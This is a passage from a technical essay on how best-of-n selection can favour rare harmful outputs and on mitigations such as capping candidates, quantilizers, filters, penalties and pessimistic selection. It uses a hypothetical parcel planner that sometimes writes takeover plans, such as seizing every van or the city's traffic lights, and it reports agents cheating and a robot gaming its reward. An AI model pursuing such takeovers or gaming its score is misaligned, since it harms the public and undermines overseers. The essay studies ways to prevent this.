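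An engineer who fitted the ordinary floods perfectly but ignored the storms would expect a flood of 9.2 metres once in 1,000 years. With storms included, the river reaches that height about once in 167 years, and the true 1,000-year flood is 15.6 metres. Ordinary floods and storm floods contribute equally at about 7 metres, which the river exceeds about once in 58 years. A 30-year record therefore comes mostly from the range where ordinary floods dominate.

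Roop-Eckart, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments*, studied the Pueblo Dam in Colorado. Snowmelt causes most of the yearly peak flows there, but summer rainstorms cause most of the largest ones. The researchers estimated how often water would flow over the top of the dam, which could destroy it, using 81 years of gauge readings, estimates of three earlier floods and geological evidence about older ones.

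US rules allow no more than one expected death per 1,000 years. An earlier study estimated that a failure would kill between 131 and 376 people, so the dam should overflow less than once in 131,000 to 376,000 years. The team calculated the interval for three flood shapes, because a long flood fills the reservoir more than a short one with the same peak.

| Model of yearly peak flows | Estimated interval between overflows | Meets the standard? |
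|---|---|---|
| Standard single curve | 119,000 to 663,000 years | Depends on the flood shape |
| Two-component curve | 25,000 to 44,000 years | No, for any of the three shapes |

The two curves give nearly the same 100-year flood, so checking them against common floods would not reveal the problem. But a flood that occurs once in 1,000 years under the single curve occurs roughly once in 525 years under the two-component curve.

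The two-component curve fitted the record much better, even after a penalty for having seven adjustable parameters instead of three. However, the team also tried two other two-component curves, and one fitted barely better than the best single curve, while the other fitted worse after the same penalty. The result therefore depends on the shape of each component as well as on having two of them.

Roop-Eckart and colleagues warn that their study is illustrative and should not guide decisions about the dam. In an earlier physical simulation of storms and runoff, the dam met the standard. Eighty-one years of readings are not a reliable guide to events that happen once in 100,000 years, whichever curve is used.

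The parcel company would have the same problem if it fitted one curve to the number of vans each sampled plan rents. A sample of 1,000 plans has a 90% chance of containing no takeover plan. The curve might then predict that the most extreme of 10,000 plans rents a few dozen vans, when that plan actually rents every van in the city. Jones and colleagues' forecasts have a similar weakness if the riskiest prompts work through a mechanism that is absent from the top ten in the test.

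US flood guidelines recommend separating floods by cause and fitting a curve to each group. This was difficult at Pueblo because both kinds of flood occur in the same season and the records often don't name a cause. The parcel company's staff can sort plans by method more easily because they can read them, but they can't fit a curve to a kind of plan they have never seen.

### Base rates large enough to count

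Some unwanted behaviour is common enough to count directly. In the turn-level experiment described earlier, agents cheated in 0.9% of attempts without selection. The table shows what best-of-n on whole attempts would do at that base rate and at three hypothetical ones, assuming full separation.

| Attempts with cheating (ε) | 1/ε | Switch point (n) | Chance that the best of 10 attempts is a cheat |
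|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (measured) | 111 | 77 | 9% |
| 4% (invented) | 25 | 17 | 34% |
| 8% (invented) | 12.5 | 8 | 57% |
| 20% (invented) | 5 | 3 | 89% |

At rates like these, selection would matter at ordinary sampling budgets. If 0.9% of attempts were cheats, a developer who kept the best of 100 would select a cheat 60% of the time. Measuring that rate would take only a few thousand attempts, since 3,000 would contain about 27 cheats.

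The assumption about scores may be wrong. Cheating often raises a score, but a scorer that detects the cheating can rank that attempt last. In the turn-level experiment, selection did not raise the rate of cheating. The table therefore shows upper limits for independent attempts with a single base rate.

Base rates probably also differ between tasks. If a 0.9% average cheating rate came entirely from one of 25 equally common tasks, the rate on that task would be 22.5%, and best-of-n selection would usually choose a cheating plan there with as few as three candidates.

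## Ways to limit selection of the rare class

### Capping the number of candidates

A company that knows an upper bound on the base rate ε can use it to cap n. The chance of executing a takeover plan is at most nε, so a company that tolerates a chance r per decision should sample at most r/ε candidates. The cap doesn't require changing the planner or its scores.

The drawback is a weaker ordinary plan. The table assumes, as before, that the predicted on-time rates of ordinary plans are normally distributed with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

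| Tolerated chance of a takeover plan | Largest n allowed | Expected on-time rate of the best ordinary plan | Loss compared with 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 86.5% | 1.2 points |
| 1% | 100 | 85.0% | 2.7 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 83.1% | 4.6 points |
| 0.01% | 1 | 80.0% | 7.7 points |

The first tenfold cut in n lowers the top score the least, because the top score grows slowly when n is large. The last cut, from ten candidates to one, lowers it by 3.1 points.

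If the company can quantify the harm of a takeover plan, it can choose the n with the highest average true value. Under full separation, the best n is about 250 when a takeover plan is 10 standard deviations worse than the average ordinary plan, about 40 when it is 100 worse, and 6 when it is 1,000 worse. When it is more than about 5,600 worse, adding even a second candidate lowers the average true value. The company should then not select at all, and it may not want to use the planner either. Capping n cannot reduce the risk below that of the base policy, and 1,000 unselected decisions a year still carry a 9.5% chance of at least one takeover plan.

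A company can also look for the n at which selection starts to do harm, and cap n there. Gui and colleagues tried this on public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering five kinds of task and 13 reward models. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all in code generation, the top-scoring answers were correct less often than average. For these six, they chose caps using half of the data and tested them on the other half. The caps raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. A softer selection rule, applied to every task, gained almost as much.

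This kind of test only finds failures common enough to appear in the pool. Gui and colleagues prove that if two scorers differ only in how they treat the top share δ of outputs, their best-of-n results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the range of true values. Under full separation, takeover plans fill the top 0.01%, so they could change a best-of-32 result by at most about 0.3% of that range. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

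### Choosing at random from the top

A company may want to sample many plans without always executing the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor proposed a rule for this, the quantilizer, in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. *New paper*, MIRI's 2015 announcement of it, explains that a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected score. A 1% quantilizer would pick at random from the best 1% of plans the parcel planner could write.

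Every plan in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, and every other plan has probability zero. So no class can become more than 1/q times as likely, and the chance of a takeover plan is at most ε/q.

The same limit holds if the company samples N plans and picks at random from the best qN. The batch contains Nε takeover plans on average, and each has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being picked, so the chance of picking a takeover plan is at most ε/q, whatever N is. With 10,000 candidates and a shortlist of 100, that chance is 1%, compared with 63% for best-of-10,000.

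Best-of-n with n = 1/q has the same limit on how much more likely a plan can become. The table compares the two methods under full separation. The average scores are for a planner with no rare class.

| Fraction (q) | Equivalent n | Takeover chance, quantilizer | Takeover chance, best-of-n | Average score in standard deviations, quantilizer | Average score in standard deviations, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
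| 10% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.75 | 1.54 |
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 1.0% | 2.67 | 2.51 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% | 3.37 | 3.24 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 3.96 | 3.85 |

The quantilizer has the higher average score because about 37% of best-of-100 winners come from below the top 1% of plans. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains Taylor's proof that no rule with the same ceiling can achieve a higher average score. A quantilizer follows the best strategy under such a ceiling, giving the top plan as much probability as the ceiling allows, then the next plan, until no probability is left. At q = 1%, though, it raises the expected on-time rate only from 85.0% to 85.3%, and approximating it with 10,000 candidates takes 100 times as much sampling as best-of-100.

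A quantilizer also switches completely to takeover plans if q is too small. Under full separation, the chance of selecting a takeover plan rises in proportion to 1/q and reaches 100% when q equals the base rate of such plans.

### Whether the base policy is safe enough

The guarantee limits a quantilizer's expected harm only relative to that of its base policy. In the example where a takeover plan costs other people 50 million euros, the unselected planner causes an expected loss of 5,000 euros per decision, and a 1% quantilizer could raise this to 500,000 euros. The guarantee covers harms nobody has thought of, which is an advantage over filters and penalties, but it is useful only if the base policy's average harm is tiny.

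In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) makes this condition precise by splitting true value into the score and an unscored part. If the average unscored harm under the base policy is at most k, and no plan has an unscored benefit, the quantilizer's expected unscored harm is at most k/q. A similar guarantee holds if unscored benefits have an upper limit. Without such a limit, there is no guarantee. A base policy could look harmless because a few very beneficial plans offset many bad ones, and a quantilizer might drop the beneficial plans and keep the bad ones.

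Carey tested quantilizers trained on recorded human play in three simulated tasks. In one, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, while the true goal was to stay up and travel far. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers earned more true reward than score-maximising agents in all three tasks. A 1% quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task for which the theoretical guarantee held. The pinball data contained only 380 games, so the top 1% provided only about four games to learn from.

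Quantilizers also have a weakness when decisions are repeated, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a takeover requires three separate decisions, and the base policy makes each one 1 time in 100, so that it produces the takeover once in a million attempts. A 10% quantilizer applied to each decision could make each one ten times as likely, and the whole takeover 1,000 times as likely. Applying the quantilizer once to complete three-step plans would limit the increase to tenfold.

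### Making the class rarer

Safety training and filters reduce ε. When the classes' scores are fully separated, a tenfold cut in ε lets the company sample ten times as many candidates at the same risk. This postpones the switch by one year if n grows tenfold a year, or by 3.3 years if n doubles every year. The same cut has a much larger effect when the scores overlap. With a gap of two standard deviations between the classes, it raises by about 1,500-fold the n at which the switch happens, which postpones the switch by more than ten years if n doubles every year.

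Filtering is most efficient after scoring. Reviewers can start with the highest-ranked plan and move down the list until one passes, which selects the same plan as filtering the whole batch first. Under full separation, a batch of 10,000 contains one takeover plan on average, so reviewers who recognise every takeover plan would read about two plans per decision. If they miss 1% of takeover plans at random, the chance of executing one falls from 63% to about 1%.

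When a filter's errors are not random, adding a second filter may not help. Suppose a program blocks every plan to rent all the vans but misses every plan to control the traffic lights, and a tenth of takeover plans are of the second kind. The base rate then falls to 1 in 100,000. A second program that missed the same plans would not reduce it further, but one that independently caught 90% of all takeover plans would reduce it to 1 in a million.

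Retraining the planner on its own winners can undo a cut in the rare class's frequency, since a single round with best-of-10 cancels a tenfold cut. Checking that the cut worked also takes a larger sample. By the 3/N rule, lowering the upper limit on the frequency by a factor of ten requires ten times as many sampled plans, with none from the rare class.

Selection can't switch to the rare class if that class has a base rate of exactly zero, but any higher rate leaves the switch possible. The company could, for example, revoke the planner's access to the shared traffic system, so that no plan to control the lights could be carried out, however many it wrote. Each such restriction blocks only one route to a takeover.

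### Penalising the class in the score

The company could instead subtract points from any plan that looks like a takeover. Whether this works depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for takeover plans and other plans. If both distributions are normal with equal spread, a penalty narrows the gap between their means. When that gap is three standard deviations, a penalty of one standard deviation moves the switch point from 72,000 candidates to 22 million, and a penalty of two moves it to 2 × 10^21. A penalty of three makes the distributions identical, and the selected plan is then a takeover 1 time in 10,000 at every n.

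A penalty on takeover plans can be too small to change which plan the planner selects. Suppose all takeover plans score between 97% and 100%. A 5-point penalty lowers their scores to between 92% and 95%, but the best of 10,000 ordinary plans averages 87.7%. The planner would still almost always execute a takeover plan when one appeared.

If takeover plans have the wider spread, any fixed penalty only delays the switch. In the earlier example with equal averages and twice the spread, a penalty of one standard deviation moves the switch point from about 880,000 candidates to about 7.7 million. To prevent the switch, the penalty would have to increase with the score. In that example, halving each takeover plan's distance from the average would give both classes the same distribution.

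The scorer must also detect the plans it is supposed to penalise. If it detects a random 90% of them and penalises those so heavily that they are never selected, the other 10% keep their full advantage, so the company has only cut the base rate tenfold.

### Pessimistic selection

A pessimistic method treats very high scores with suspicion, because they are where the scorer is most likely to be wrong. The method of Huang and colleagues, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each plan the probability

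base probability × max(0, (score − λ)/β).

The company chooses β, which controls how cautious the selection is, and the method sets λ so that the probabilities add up to one. The method never selects plans that score below λ. Above λ, the multiplier rises linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as in penalised training.

To apply the rule, the method samples N plans and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through sampled plans one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. Once N is large enough, more candidates only bring the result closer to the formula, so, unlike in best-of-n, N doesn't determine the selection pressure.

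The straight line raises the probability of a rare class far less than the exponential tilt does. Suppose that all ordinary plans have the same score and takeover plans score 6 points higher. Under the straight line, takeover plans become about 1 + 6/β times as likely. At β = 0.65 points, that is a tenfold increase, to 0.1%, while the exponential tilt with the same β makes them half of all plans. But the two methods use β to penalize different measures of divergence, so the same β does not mean the same degree of caution.

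A ceiling also holds for any scores. The multipliers must average 1 over the base policy, which forces λ to be at least the average score minus β. If S is the highest possible score and J the average, no plan can become more than

1 + (S − J)/β

times as likely. For the parcel planner, with S = 100 and J = 80, setting β to at least 0.20 points keeps the chance of a takeover plan at or below about 1%.

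With normal scores and a gap of three standard deviations, pessimistic selection at β = 0.20 has an actual chance of about 0.21% of choosing a plan from the rare class, and the expected on-time rate of an ordinary plan is 83.7%. A quantilizer with q = 4.3% has the same risk and a higher on-time rate, 84.3%. The quantilizer is therefore the better way to limit a known class in this example, and the reason to use pessimistic selection is its guarantee against errors in the score.

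### What the pessimistic guarantee covers

Huang and colleagues prove that, for large enough N, the regret of their method is at most a constant times

√(C × e²) + βC + e²/β.

Here e is again the scorer's root-mean-square error, and C measures how far the comparison policy departs from the base policy. If the comparison policy makes every plan it uses 50 times as likely as the base policy does, C is 50. This expression does not grow with N, a property that Huang and colleagues call scaling-monotonic. Performance can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the limit, but cannot fall below the limit. With the best choice of β, regret shrinks in proportion to e, while the general guarantee for best-of-n shrinks only as e^(2/3).

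In the experiments on maths word problems, pessimistic selection helped most with the weakest scorer. With Phi-3-Mini as the language model and OASST as the scorer, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while pessimistic selection with a well-chosen β raised it by 0.9%. With ArmoRM as the scorer, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimistic selection raised it by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

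Whether the guarantee covers takeover plans depends on what counts as true reward. If it means only the on-time rate, the scores of takeover plans are accurate and e can be zero. The guarantee then favours a small β, and the ideal result is to execute a takeover plan every time. Performance would not degrade with N, but only because the measure leaves out the harm.

If true reward includes the harm, the high scores of takeover plans are errors and the guarantee applies, but it may be too weak to help. Suppose a takeover plan's true value is 1,000 points below its score and all other scores are exact. The root-mean-square error is then 1,000 × √(1/10,000), or 10 points. Since C is at least 1, the limit on regret is on the order of 10 points or more, and 10 points is five times the standard deviation of ordinary plans. The ceiling on the multiplier is more informative in this case because it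 holds whether or not the scores are accurate.

*From Curiosity to Caution* criticises Huang and colleagues' method as too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones. The paper instead lowers the scores of individual answers that look atypical. It trains a small network to predict the scorer's internal features on typical answers, then subtracts a multiple of the network's prediction error from each answer's score. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike those in training. The table gives accuracy at 512 candidates, with OASST as the scorer and a predictor trained only on the first set of problems.

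| Problems | Score alone | Penalty alone | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On two of the three sets, ignoring the score and choosing the most typical answer worked best, so part of the gain came from relying less on a poor scorer. For the parcel planner, the penalty would help only if the scorer treated takeover plans as atypical. But a plan to rent every van might look much like a plan to rent three, and an excellent plan that involves no takeover might lose more points because it is of an unfamiliar kind.

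Hsu and colleagues use their finding about high scores to build a rule that estimates the upper tail of scores for each prompt and moves towards best-of-n or pessimism accordingly. This is risky for a class with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, because most small batches contain no plans from it, and a batch with one takeover plan has the kind of isolated high score that moves the rule towards best-of-n.

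### Limiting capability in general

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general argument for limiting selection. It considers an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score, where the score depends only on outcomes. It compares this agent with an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or about what people want. An untrained neural network controlling a robot is one example, and the robot would probably fall over and do no further harm.

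The paper counts performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which is set no higher than the value of the best uninformed policy. That policy is therefore safe by definition, though the robot example gives a reason to find this plausible. The parcel planner's base policy, however, has learned enough about cities in training to write takeover plans, so the paper's result does not show that a random draw from such a planner is safe.

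They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the score to contain at least D/p bits of information about people's preferences. Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as the threshold rises above what an agent would achieve by maximising a random objective. The bound divides by p because, if most outcomes are out of reach, the score has to identify many safe ones for the agent to find one it can attain.

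The size of this requirement depends heavily on p. If the threshold is 0.5 and the figure for a random objective is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is 1 in a million, the score then needs about 2.3 million bits. One comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so this would take more than seven times as many comparisons as the 300,000 in Aouad and colleagues' largest experiment, which is expensive but possible. If p is 1 in a trillion, collecting enough comparisons would be hopeless. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be prohibitive, because an outcome in their model is an entire future course of events and specifying even one might take terabytes.

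The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This isn't true of people's preferences, since someone who objects to a delayed ambulance in one city will object to one in the next. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, but p then becomes the chance of reaching the easiest group to reach. If one broad group, such as "the city carries on as usual", is easy to reach, p is close to 1 and the requirement nearly disappears. They reply that, in a deterministic environment, a group of similar outcomes may be as hard to reach as any one of its members. This is plausible for narrow groups but less so for broad ones.

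Their proposed limit on capability is also the exponential tilt. The agent maximises λ times its expected score minus the KL divergence from the best uninformed policies, so λ corresponds to 1/β. They prove that if those policies sometimes differ in true value, then however few bits the score may contain, some score and some λ above zero do better than the uninformed policies. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It doesn't provide a way to find λ, estimate the gain, or tell whether a company's existing score would work.

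A very weak tilt raises average true value only if score and true value have a positive covariance under the base policy. Suppose the parcel planner's score is exact for ordinary plans, and takeover plans score three standard deviations above the ordinary average but have a true value L standard deviations below it. The covariance is then about 1 − 3εL, which is negative once L exceeds about 3,300. Beyond that point, even the slightest tilt towards higher scores lowers average true value, and the company would need a different score before any λ could help.

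Later in 2026, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) replaced the uninformed policy with a more natural baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. It measures how catastrophic an outcome is by how far it falls from this baseline towards the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. An outcome can fall below the baseline without being catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase or a parcel company rents every van in a city for three months. Under the new baseline, an unselected planner can also count as harmful, because its occasional takeover plans could leave people worse off than having no planner.
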